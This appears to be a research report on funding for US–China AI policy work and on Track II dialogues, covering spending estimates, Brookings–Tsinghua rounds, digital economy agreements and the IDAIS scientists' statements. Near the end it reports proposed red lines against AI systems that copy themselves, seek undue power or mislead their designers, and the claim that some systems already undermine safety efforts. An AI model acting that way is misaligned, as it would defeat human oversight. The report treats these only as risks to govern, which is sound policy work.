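One of the centre's early studies tested a widely circulated Washington estimate of Chinese spending on AI. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, put total spending on AI systems in China at $12 billion for 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish a method or say that she meant government money or research, though commentators often assumed both. In 2019 an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, compared her $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

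*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) uses Chinese budget documents to estimate government spending on AI research and development (R&D). The Ministry of Finance reported 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) of government R&D spending in 2018, but not how much of it went to AI. The paper therefore estimates AI's share of two large programmes and applies those shares to the national totals.

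Acharya and Arnold estimated spending on basic AI research from National Natural Science Foundation of China grants. A search of grant titles and abstracts for terms such as "machine learning" found that 3.1% of the money went to AI. The foundation's own breakdown of its main programme gave 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. Acharya and Arnold used a range of 1–3%, or $90–290 million.

Most of the money was for applied research and development. The paper estimated AI's share of this spending from the National Key R&D Programs, which publish calls for bids on specific sub-projects. It reviewed 40 calls covering 594 sub-projects. Only 22 sub-projects passed a strict test, which required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or an AI method such as neural networks. A looser test that included robotics and "smart" systems raised the number to 85. After adjusting for the size of each programme,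 the paper put AI's share at 3–10%, or $1.6–5.4 billion.

The military estimate was much rougher. About 37% of the ministry's total science spending had no line item. Acharya and Arnold presumed that at least some of this was military. They thought it highly unlikely that all of it was, but counted all of it to set a rough bound. They then assumed that 60% went to research and that AI made up 1–10% of that research. This added $0.3–2.7 billion, for a total of $2.0–8.4 billion.

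They asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude, because each step of the estimate has obvious weaknesses. For instance, the calls used to represent calendar year 2018 ran from October 2018 to August 2019 and did not say how much money each sub-project would get. The conclusion that spending was below $70 billion is much safer than the estimate, because $70 billion is more than the ministry's reported figure for research and development in all fields. Even a very large error in AI's share could not raise the estimate to that level. The study put Chinese spending on roughly the same scale as American plans for 2020, which were nearly $1 billion for civilian agencies and $4 billion for the Pentagon.

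Acharya and Arnold also looked at "guidance funds", state-backed venture capital funds whose announced targets often appear in claims that China is outspending the United States. They found 48 funds with a plausible link to AI and combined targets of $628 billion. But Chinese guidance funds overall had raised no more than a third of what they announced, and the 48 also invested in many other technologies. On generous assumptions, $2–8 billion might have reached AI businesses in 2018. Most of that would have been ordinary business investment, so it does not belong in a research total.

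### Carnegie, GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, studies how China makes its AI rules. He traced its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to influences that include face-swapping apps, investigative journalism and papers from technology companies. His work suggests that Chinese regulation is more a process in which outside experts can sometimes get an idea adopted than a series of orders from the top. If so, Western contact with those experts has some chance of influencing the rules.

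Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie $597,717 over two years for a project led by Sheehan. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* dates that support to March 2022 and records a second grant of $443,732. Both describe the subject as "international AI governance" without mentioning China. An earlier Open Philanthropy grant to Carnegie, on biosecurity, named Chinese and Indian views as its subject. The later wording may reflect caution or a project that covers more than China.

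GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) receive general support. GovAI published Ding's report in 2018 and still employs people who work on China, but its grants do not set aside money for that work. IAPS, which wrote the brief on Track II topics mentioned earlier, studies international governance, American policy and "compute governance" (control over the chips that AI needs). Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records IAPS's largest grant, $11,510,081 over two years. Good Ventures' entries for January and April 2024 add $3.8 million. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a database entry compiled from other records, lists up to $572,000 from Jaan Tallinn, of which $300,000 was a matching pledge. One of the GovAI figures below comes from Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February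 2025)*.

| Recipient | Funder and amount | Purpose | Share for China work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, $250,000; Ford, $350,000 | Translation and analysis | All |
| Stanford's security centre | Ford, $485,000 | Advanced technology in China | All, but DigiChina's part unknown |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy, $101.9 million; Hewlett, about $5.3 million | Founding and general support; cybersecurity | Unknown |
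| Carnegie (Sheehan's project) | Open Philanthropy, $1.04 million | International AI governance | Unknown, probably large |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy, $2,995,207 (2025) and $2,500,000 (undated) | General support | Unknown |
| IAPS | Open Philanthropy, $15.35 million; Tallinn, up to $572,000 | General support | Unknown |

The three grants that were certainly for China work total just under $1.1 million. The grants that covered China among other subjects total more than a hundred times as much, so any estimate of total funding for China work depends almost entirely on a guess about how much of their budgets CSET and IAPS spend on it.

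Some of the researchers also organise dialogues. Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* with Sheehan, convenes Track II meetings of American and Chinese AI experts. Webster was responsible for US–China Track II dialogues at Yale before he led DigiChina, according to Tech Policy Press' *Graham Webster*. These researchers come to meetings knowing what the Chinese government has already published. But an analyst who needs Chinese counterparts to keep coming may hesitate to criticise them.

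### Export controls or dialogue

Open Philanthropy founded CSET partly out of fear of an arms race, but some of the people and research it funded also strengthened the case for tougher competition with China. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission called in 2021 for tighter export controls and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Matheny was only one of the commission's members, and it did not speak for CSET.

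CSET's research also gave supporters of controls useful evidence. According to the South China Morning Post, its analysts examined more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts and concluded that China's military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or even more. They also identified suppliers not covered by US trade restrictions that could buy American technology and pass it on. The contracts study is much more alarming than the 2019 study, but the two don't contradict each other, because the 2019 study estimated research spending and its military figure was made with very low confidence.

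Ding's findings on chips can also support either export controls or dialogue. In 2018 none of China's ten leading chip makers specialised in GPUs, the chips best suited to training AI, while four of the American top ten did. Supporters of export controls can cite this gap as leverage. Supporters of dialogue can cite the overall score to argue that the United States was far enough ahead to negotiate without haste. Each side could also cite part of Sheehan (2024), *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, which found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied up with geopolitical competition.

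Much of the disagreement is about how China would respond to pressure. Some think holding China back gives the United States more time to make AI safe, while others expect retaliation. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum on the May 2026 summit, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute warns of a cycle in which every control leads to retaliation. He also argues that the powerful hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, call for crisis channels and joint defences, not only more export controls. Better translations can't settle how China would respond, and people can favour both controls and talks. IAPS works on both chips and international governance under the same grants, so it would be wrong to count all this money as support for dialogue.

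### A guide to Chinese ministries

After the May 2026 summit, US officials had to work out whom to meet in the official AI dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to start. Sheehan put the research to more practical use in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide in his own newsletter that matches Chinese government bodies to possible subjects. Carnegie's second grant was still running at the time, but there is no evidence that it funded the guide.

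For testing AI models, Sheehan recommends the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes and enforces most of China's binding AI rules. It spent years mainly policing political content but has recently turned to other dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control. It also has access to senior leaders, since it serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi. As far as Sheehan knows, though, it has little experience discussing technical matters with foreign officials. He would have it lead a working group rather than the whole delegation.

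Sheehan would prefer the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, to lead. He says that China's leaders gave it the job of coordinating AI policy after ChatGPT appeared but never announced this. One piece of evidence is that the NDRC has been the second-listed signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. It also has close ties to Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who ran it until 2022 and is the usual counterpart of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Singer and colleagues had found CnAISDA's exact relationship to the government unclear, but Sheehan was told that it comes under the NDRC.

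The guide suggests the science ministry for discussing AI's long-term direction and the industry ministry for practical applications. The foreign ministry suits talks on international agreements and might well lead the delegation. If so, Sheehan hopes its arms control department will take charge, because that department coordinates the ministry's AI work. In Geneva in 2024, the department for North America led instead.

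Sheehan repeatedly finds that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while the powerful ones often lack the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners. Private organisers may likewise find that the easiest guests to invite have the least influence at home.

He calls parts of the guide informed speculation, and some of it comes from unnamed people in China, so readers cannot check it. He has never worked as a diplomat, and he points out that Beijing will choose its own delegation. He does not expect a grand bargain. He thinks the most important measures for now will be those each country takes at home, and that talks can help the countries warn each other of new risks and share methods for testing models.

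## Dialogues between former officials and security experts, from 2019

Few powerful Chinese officials are willing to talk to foreigners, so private organisers have invited former officials from both countries, such as retired generals and diplomats, who still know whom to contact in government. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run the best documented of these dialogues on AI since October 2019.

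### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

Xiao Qian of CISS traces the dialogue to the World Peace Forum, a security conference that included a special session on AI in July 2019. She recalls in Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, after the forum. The Berggruen Institute's *8th World Peace Forum* gives the institute a larger role, reporting that it agreed at the forum to develop a project to limit the use of AI in weapons. Its partners were to be Fu and Ryan Hass of Brookings, who had earlier led on China at the US National Security Council. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, told the webinar that everything started between himself and "a very senior leader", whom he did not name.

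These accounts may all be true. They suggest that both funders were involved from the start and helped choose the subject, whereas most grant recipients plan a project and then look for money. In the Geraldton Guardian's *Andrew Forrest speaks out on concerns for unconstrained AI use*, Forrest says Minderoo has supported the talks since 2019. Minderoo may since have become the main or only funder. CISS credited Minderoo alone for the June 2024 round, and so did the head of the American team at the webinar in January 2025.

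Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, says talk of an AI arms race was common in both capitals by 2018. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had shown how fast AI was advancing. He feared that each country would misread the other's military projects and build up in response. The organisers started with only two countries because they thought rules on nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and later spread to other countries.

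The South China Morning Post reported that Fu led the talks with John Allen, then president of Brookings and a former commander of NATO's force in Afghanistan. Meserole says the organisers published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years, but Fu and Allen (2020) described the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, an article in Berggruen's magazine, *Noema*.

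### Inside a round

Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 members of the Chinese team. They include specialists in military law, engineering and international relations, and two retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", so outsiders can't rule out that the team includes serving officials.

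The American team is also close to government. Its head, Colin Kahl, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a researcher from the US Defense Department's National Defense University as co-moderator of a session. AI companies take part as well. Michael Sellitto, who handles geopolitics and security at Anthropic, spoke at the tenth round and chaired a session at a later meeting.

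A round lasts one or two days. The twelfth, in February 2025, included sessions on terminology and on ranking AI risks by severity, and an exercise about AI in military command systems, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). Over dinner, Xue Lan of Tsinghua answered questions about China's AI industry. Meserole thinks such dinners and side conversations did much to build trust between the teams.

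Apart from the first round in Beijing, the known in-person meetings were in third countries: Germany, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Munich has hosted at least four. The organisers scheduled the 2025 meeting there alongside the Munich Security Conference, which probably reduced travel because many of the same people attend both.

In the early rounds, each team sent the other memos in advance. Meserole considers the memos on "failure modes", the ways AI systems go wrong, among the most useful. If American officials believe that China's military doesn't understand these failures, they will expect it to deploy unsafe weapons quickly, and may skip their own safety checks to keep up. Chinese officials could reason the same way about the Americans. An accurate memo from the other side weakens this argument for haste, but only if the officials concerned learn what it says. Even then, a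 memo by a professor is only indirect evidence that the military understands the failures.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the exercises. The first ones were simple hypothetical cases, such as an AI-enabled conventional weapon used by accident, or AI-generated disinformation. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and looked for ways to stop an accident from escalating. Sometimes the Chinese team wrote the cases, and Schneider says the differences between the two teams' choices showed what each feared most.

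Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist on the Chinese team, came away thinking that AI gives commanders better information faster but creates uncertainty that could lead to escalation. He recalls that almost everyone wanted to keep humans in the loop. As Schneider acknowledges, the exercises were built around dangers that both countries share, so it isn't surprising that the players agreed. Their agreement doesn't show how either military would act in a real crisis.

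According to Brookings, the teams had agreed on several general points by April 2024. They held that the use of AI-enabled weapons should follow the laws of war, including the rules that attacks must distinguish military targets from civilians and not cause excessive civilian harm. They also held that humans should oversee such weapons to an appropriate degree and always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024. It is less clear how far the Chinese military accepts the other points. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the dialogue's participants were still waiting for comparable statements from China.

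### Two glossaries

The teams realised early that they were using key terms differently. They were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five officially recognised nuclear powers had published in 2022 after ten years of work. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and CISS reported that 25 had reached "joint interpretation".

That phrase overstates the result if it suggests agreed definitions. Brookings explains that the teams compared their governments' published definitions without trying to merge them, and each team wrote its own glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives the American definitions. It was first published in August 2024, and nine terms were added in March 2025 and another in January 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and its later companions give the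 Chinese definitions. One of these companions, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), records that the teams discussed 20 terms for AI risks and that each defined nine of them.

Some American definitions in the glossary differ from ordinary usage. "Existential risk" usually means human extinction or something about as final, but the glossary applies it to any event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. The definition of "loss of control" is closer to ordinary usage and includes deception and self-copying among the possible causes. For "meaningful human control" of a weapon, the operator must make a conscious, informed decision to use it and know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and the weapon must have been tested and its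 operator trained.

Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology group in 2023, says the group aimed to learn why the two countries define such terms differently. She finds this more useful than a compromise wording. Governments would still have the harder work of agreeing on one text for any treaty or joint rule.

### From weapons to loss of control

The subjects discussed have changed a good deal since 2019. The table's entries for the last two rounds come from Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) and *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

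| Round | Date and place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | October 2019, Beijing; February 2020, Munich; October 2020, online | Military systems that use AI |
| 9 | February 2024, Munich | Terms for weapons and autonomy |
| 10 | June 2024, Bali | 23 terms; a crisis simulation; the new government talks |
| 12 | February 2025, Munich | Catastrophic and existential risk; AI in command systems |
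| 13 | November 2025, Dubai | Ranking risks; loss of control; threats from non-state groups; nuclear weapons |
| 14 | February 2026, Munich | Loss of control; misuse by non-state groups; nuclear and biological security |

The fourteenth round also covered "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The participants still discuss military questions, but the agenda now overlaps heavily with the concerns of Coefficient Giving and Tallinn. The division described earlier, in which AI safety donors left military AI to others, is more accurate for the funding than for the topics of recent meetings.

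The teams expect different things from the technology. At the 2025 webinar, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in every area. Xiao replied that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about this and that some think AGI is near. Schneider thought leaders' beliefs mattered more, because a government that thinks it has AGI may hand it decisions about war.

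### A pandemic and two changes of president

The teams had met twice in person before Covid stopped travel, and Meserole thinks the relationships they had formed made it possible to continue the dialogue online. By February 2024 they had completed nine rounds.

They also continued when Biden replaced Trump in 2021 and when Trump returned in January 2025. The twelfth round took place less than a month after his second inauguration. Xiao gives several reasons, including a shared belief that scholars should prepare the ground when governments are not ready to talk. But she admits that new sanctions made meetings harder to hold and that political tension limited what the teams achieved. Hass says in a Brookings podcast that some meetings seemed to make no progress, while others brought sudden advances.

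Private funding probably also helped the dialogue survive. Foundations paid at least part of the cost, so the project didn't depend on a new American administration renewing a budget. Beijing could have ended the dialogue at any time by keeping the Chinese team at home, so the dialogue's survival suggests that the Chinese government wanted it to continue, or at least did not object. In June 2026 the total was still 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

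### The meeting in Thailand

Another group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand in May 2024 and discussed military AI, at about the time of the official talks in Geneva. The meeting was part of a series that began discussing AI around 2018. This series is separate from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which held its ninth round in February 2024 and its tenth in June. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* names neither the organiser nor a funder. The article relies mostly on interviews with two Americans before the event, so it is better evidence of their plans than of the results.

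One of the two was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other, a former senior official, spoke anonymously. When Shanahan joined around 2020, the group was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He says the two sides talked past each other until both put their positions in writing.

Then the group turned to testing. The anonymous official describes an exercise with two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, in which one country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The weapon's owner insists that an algorithm failed and that nobody meant to fire. In a tense situation, the other country will not believe this unless the owner can produce evidence from before the accident, such as records of how it tested the weapon. General principles about responsible AI do not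 help here. The official believes this exercise persuaded the Chinese participants to discuss technical detail.

For the Thailand meeting, the American team wanted to finalise standards for testing and evaluating military AI, including how to investigate accidents. Neither country would let the other's government investigate its armed forces, so the standards would need to give each some reason to believe that its rival had found the cause of an accident and would not use the weapon again until it was fixed. Such standards would be more useful in an accident than a glossary, but DefenseScoop does not report whether the participants finished them. The group planned to turn next to the use of generative AI in making chemical and biological weapons.

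The anonymous official also recalls a Chinese participant proposing a "75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25% risk of an accident, and he replied by asking what harm that would do: "One dead American?" The official thought the participant might have been joking.

China has at least one more AI dialogue led by former officials. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs held its third meeting with American counterparts by video on 28 February 2025, two weeks after the Munich round, according to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025). Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and Xue Lan, the dinner speaker in Munich, both took part. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. The same people appear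 in several of them, so there are probably fewer than 12 separate channels.

### The digital economy agreements, 2023 to 2025

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund, a Chinese investment fund, run a dialogue on the digital economy. Its subjects include AI, semiconductors, data flows and, in some years, electric cars or 6G. Each meeting ends with a published list of joint recommendations, so readers can see how the delegates' positions changed.

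Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the American delegations in 2023 and 2024. Most of the other delegates came from business, trade, law and chip research. No job title listed for either year mentions AI. One Chinese delegate in 2024 ran the foreign exchange office of a Beijing city government bureau, although the dialogue is officially for former officials and private experts.

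The table sets out the main recommendations on AI from three National Committee on U.S.-China Relations documents, all titled *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*. The first column of recommendations comes from the 2023 document, and the others come from the 2024 and 2025 documents. "Bletchley" refers to the series of AI summits that Britain began in 2023.

| Subject | December 2023, Suzhou | October 2024, Washington | October 2025, Beijing |
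|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks | Begin before May 2024; add a Track 1.5 process | Continue, with more topics | Begin bilateral talks on AI safety and security |
| Terminology | Write a glossary | None | Find common ground on "safety" and "security" |
| Testing models | Agree on a process for reviewing models | Encourage companies to test models with the network of AI safety institutes | Make the two countries' testing methods compatible |
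| International rules | Stay consistent with Bletchley and other efforts | Take full part in Bletchley; China to consider a safety institute | Set up a minimal global framework; promote red lines at the UN |
| Loss of control | None | None | High-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts |
| Cyberattacks | None | Consider banning malware in each other's critical infrastructure | No attacks on AI data centres or critical infrastructure |
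| AI chips | Avoid export restrictions based on national security | Consider relaxing controls for civilian use, with checks | Issue permits for uses that don't affect national security |
| Joint work | Health care, climate, ordinary business uses | Climate, health care | Health care, biotechnology, green technology |

Agreement on the dangers of AI grew. In 2023 the delegates mentioned "unacceptable safety, economic, or social risks" without saying much about them. Two years later, they wanted a special dialogue on loss of control and a rule against attacking AI data centres. Their testing proposal also became more realistic. With compatible methods, a laboratory in Shanghai could repeat an American test and compare the results, even if the two governments disagreed about which results were safe enough.

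The two delegations asked for less relief from chip export restrictions each year. In 2023 they wanted no national security restrictions on AI chip exports. The American delegates endorsed this even though Washington had tightened the restrictions only two months earlier. By 2025 both delegations expected the restrictions on the most advanced chips to continue and recommended permits for harmless uses.

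The delegates raise joint work in health care and climate every time, in similar words. They also repeat the call for official talks, but that repetition has more to do with the governments than with the delegates. In 2024 official talks existed, and the delegates asked for them to cover more topics. A year later there were no regular talks, and the delegates called official contact "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained". They also concluded that Track II was often the only place where serious discussion still happened, though organisers of Track II have an interest in that conclusion.

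The recommendations are weak evidence that the delegates had influence. China launched CnAISDA four months after the 2024 delegates suggested a Chinese AI safety institute, but the Carnegie study of CnAISDA shows that people in Beijing and Shanghai had already been working on rival versions of the idea. When the 2023 delegates called for a bilingual glossary, Brookings and Tsinghua had already been working on one for months or years. Either the delegates did not know about it or they wanted one on commercial AI. In 2025 the delegates proposed a separate AI discussion focused on commercial uses, including companies' safety practices.

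The two teams did not agree on everything. In 2023 only the American team called on China to stop preventing foreign businesspeople from leaving the country, and only the Chinese team linked cooperation on AI to American chip exports and freer data flows.

### Ford's grant to Beijing Grandview

One grant for Track II work went directly to a recipient in China. In August 2021 the Ford Foundation approved $209,000 for Beijing Grandview, which is registered as a limited company. The grant ran from September 2021 to February 2023 and paid for dialogues and research on "critical issues in US-China relations". Ford files it under international affairs and does not mention AI. Grandview may have spent some of the money on AI, but this evidence is not enough to count the grant as AI funding.

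The Overseas NGO Law bars foreign groups from using companies as Chinese partners only if they have no registered office, and Ford has an office in Beijing. A registered office may carry out and pay for work within its approved plan, and the law does not forbid it from paying a company. This is the most likely legal basis for Ford's arrangement, although Ford's grant record does not give one. Most AI safety donors would have to open an office before they could do the same.

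Ford's funding for Grandview came to about $11,600 a month for dialogues and research together, and the Packard Foundation's first grant for the scientists' dialogues came to $25,000 a month. These figures give a rough idea of what such work costs, though either may cover only part of the total. Brookings and CISS have published no comparable figures.

### Did other donors buy better access?

The only funders publicly linked to the dialogues in this section are Berggruen, Minderoo and Ford, all from outside AI safety. The funders of the Thailand meeting are unknown, and the National Committee's agreements of 2023 and 2024 list delegates but no donors. An AI safety donor could therefore have provided some of the undisclosed funding.

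The members of these dialogues were well connected. The American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and had another meeting planned for afterwards. The anonymous official describes talking to old colleagues "over a beer" and hopes that the Chinese participants do something similar. There is little evidence about whether they do. Fu Ying's rank and the presence of retired colonels make it plausible that reports reached people in power, but outsiders cannot see who read them.

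It is much less clear that the choice of donor made the difference. Fu, Hass and Allen had their contacts before any foundation funded the dialogues, and could presumably have used them with Open Philanthropy's money too. Former defence officials also suit a dialogue about weapons, whoever pays for it. Forrest is a partial exception, if his conversation with a senior leader helped start the project. A donor with no position in debates about AI risk might also make some officials more comfortable, but none of the participants quoted here gives that as a reason for attending.

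Former officials can also lose their personal access after an election. Kahl served under Biden, and most of the political appointees he worked with would have left the Pentagon by the time he went to Dubai in November 2025. His team could still share its knowledge of the Chinese participants with the Trump administration, but it probably had fewer contacts there.

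## The scientists' dialogues and their joint statements, from 2023

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) rely on some of the best-known computer scientists in China and the West, joined by lawyers, policy experts and a few former officials. Scientists have fewer contacts in defence ministries than retired generals do, but their standing doesn't depend on who wins an election. The group has met five times since October 2023 and published a joint statement each time. This makes IDAIS easier to judge than the more private Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, because anyone can compare what the scientists asked for with what companies and governments later did.

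### From FAR.AI to the Safe AI Forum

Four professors convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have each won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Ya-Qin Zhang was president of Baidu before founding an AI institute at Tsinghua. The meeting's partners were FAR.AI, the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research group, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

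FAR.AI developed the meeting with Fynn Heide, then a research scholar at GovAI, and Conor McGurk. Heide and McGurk later founded the Safe AI Forum. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* describes the Forum as initially a "fiscally sponsored" project, meaning that an established charity received its donations and handled its legal duties. The Forum became a separate organisation in the second half of 2024. This probably explains why one of Jaan Tallinn's grants for the Forum that year formally went to FAR.AI.

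The Forum has had different partners for each later meeting. BAAI helped host the Beijing meeting, and the Berggruen Institute co-hosted the Venice meeting. The partners in Shanghai were Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting at the Royal Society. In mainland China, a Chinese co-host can also serve as the partner that the Overseas NGO Law requires.

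The known grants to the Forum, listed earlier, total $2,697,513. Only $950,000 of that, about 35%, was explicitly for the dialogues: Tallinn's $500,000 through his Initiative Committee and both of Packard's grants. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, presumably knew it was supporting the dialogues, since they are the Forum's best-known work. But the Forum also does research and advises other organisations, and Open Philanthropy has not said how much of its money was for each activity. Good Ventures lists Open Philanthropy's two grants on its own site but doesn't add a date.

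All the dated grants were made after 2023, so it is unclear who paid for the first meeting. The co-hosts may also have covered some costs that do not appear in any grant database. The Packard Foundation halved its support in 2026 and moved it from "Special Initiatives" to its programme on democracy, rights and governance. That could mean the dialogues are now a regular part of Packard's giving, though at a lower level.

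The organisers write in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* that the Forum accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories. Company staff can still take part. Sam Bowman of Anthropic has signed two statements, and the head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing.

### Five statements

The table's signatory counts come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The organisers' other account includes one or two more signatories for some of the statements, so the counts for the first three meetings could be slightly low.

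| Meeting | Signatories | Main subject | Money requested for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | Registration, audits and shutdown | At least a third of developers' AI research spending, and at least the same proportion from governments |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | Five red lines | At least a third of the AI research budgets of developers and governments |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | Emergencies, proof of safety, verification | Global funds worth "a significant fraction" of AI research spending |
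| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | Deception and loss of control | Investment in safer designs, no figure |
| London, April 2026 | Includes the four founders | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Public investment, no figure |

At Oxford, the scientists wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including copies of open-source models. Governments would also monitor large data centres and require independent audits. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The scientists put off defining the red lines.

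The Oxford statement's warning about existential risk is stronger in Chinese than in English. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades. The Chinese version uses *jiang*, "will", so this warning was not toned down for a Chinese audience.

The second meeting produced the text that people cite most. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five prohibitions:

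- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create other systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
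- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The line on power forbids an action, while the lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a system could cross them in a laboratory without harming anyone. An ability is easier to test for in advance, but ordinary progress in programming skill may be enough to cross such a line. The statement also provides no numerical threshold or judge to determine what counts as "unduly", "substantially" or "serious".

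It does include a plan for enforcement. Developers would have to show, through tests or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines. Countries would adopt matching rules, and a country's companies could sell abroad only if its rules passed an international audit. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* reported the signatories' comparison with Cold War cooperation against nuclear war.

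In Venice, the scientists turned to the institutions that such a system would need. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. One is an international body through which national AI safety authorities would agree on registering models, reporting incidents and planning for emergencies. They would also agree on "tripwires", signs of danger that trigger a response.

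Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that a design is safe, as engineers in other dangerous industries already do. This requirement would start at an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Weaker models would need only limited testing. Models would be audited before release and monitored afterwards, because AI systems may behave unexpectedly when they interact with each other.

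The third proposal was for research on verification, meaning ways to check whether a developer or another country is telling the truth about its AI. An inspector might use an outside audit, tamper-proof software records or a mechanism built into the chips. It is hard to do this without giving away commercial or military secrets. The signatories wanted governments and philanthropists to fund the research jointly so that it would be independent.

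The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was the first to treat loss of control as already emerging in existing systems. The signatories wrote that some systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They again asked for safety evidence from developers and for red lines, this time on behaviour that outsiders could verify. They also wanted more research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add protections afterwards. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that much of this repeated earlier statements and that the main change was the sense of urgency.

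The subject changed more at the London dialogue in April 2026, where the scientists put misuse of AI first and mentioned loss of control mainly as a later danger. They predicted that, within a year, criminals or terrorists with very little capacity of their own would be able to carry out some forms of cyberattack that previously only states could. They also proposed more specific remedies than before. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability in AI models that trigger tests and a delayed release, and would write these into a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises alone. Companies would give trusted defenders early access so that they could fix weaknesses first.

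On biology, the London signatories wanted mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They also asked developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. Nobody can recall such a model after release, so teaching it to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection if users can undo that training. The signatories conceded that filtering the data is only a temporary measure.

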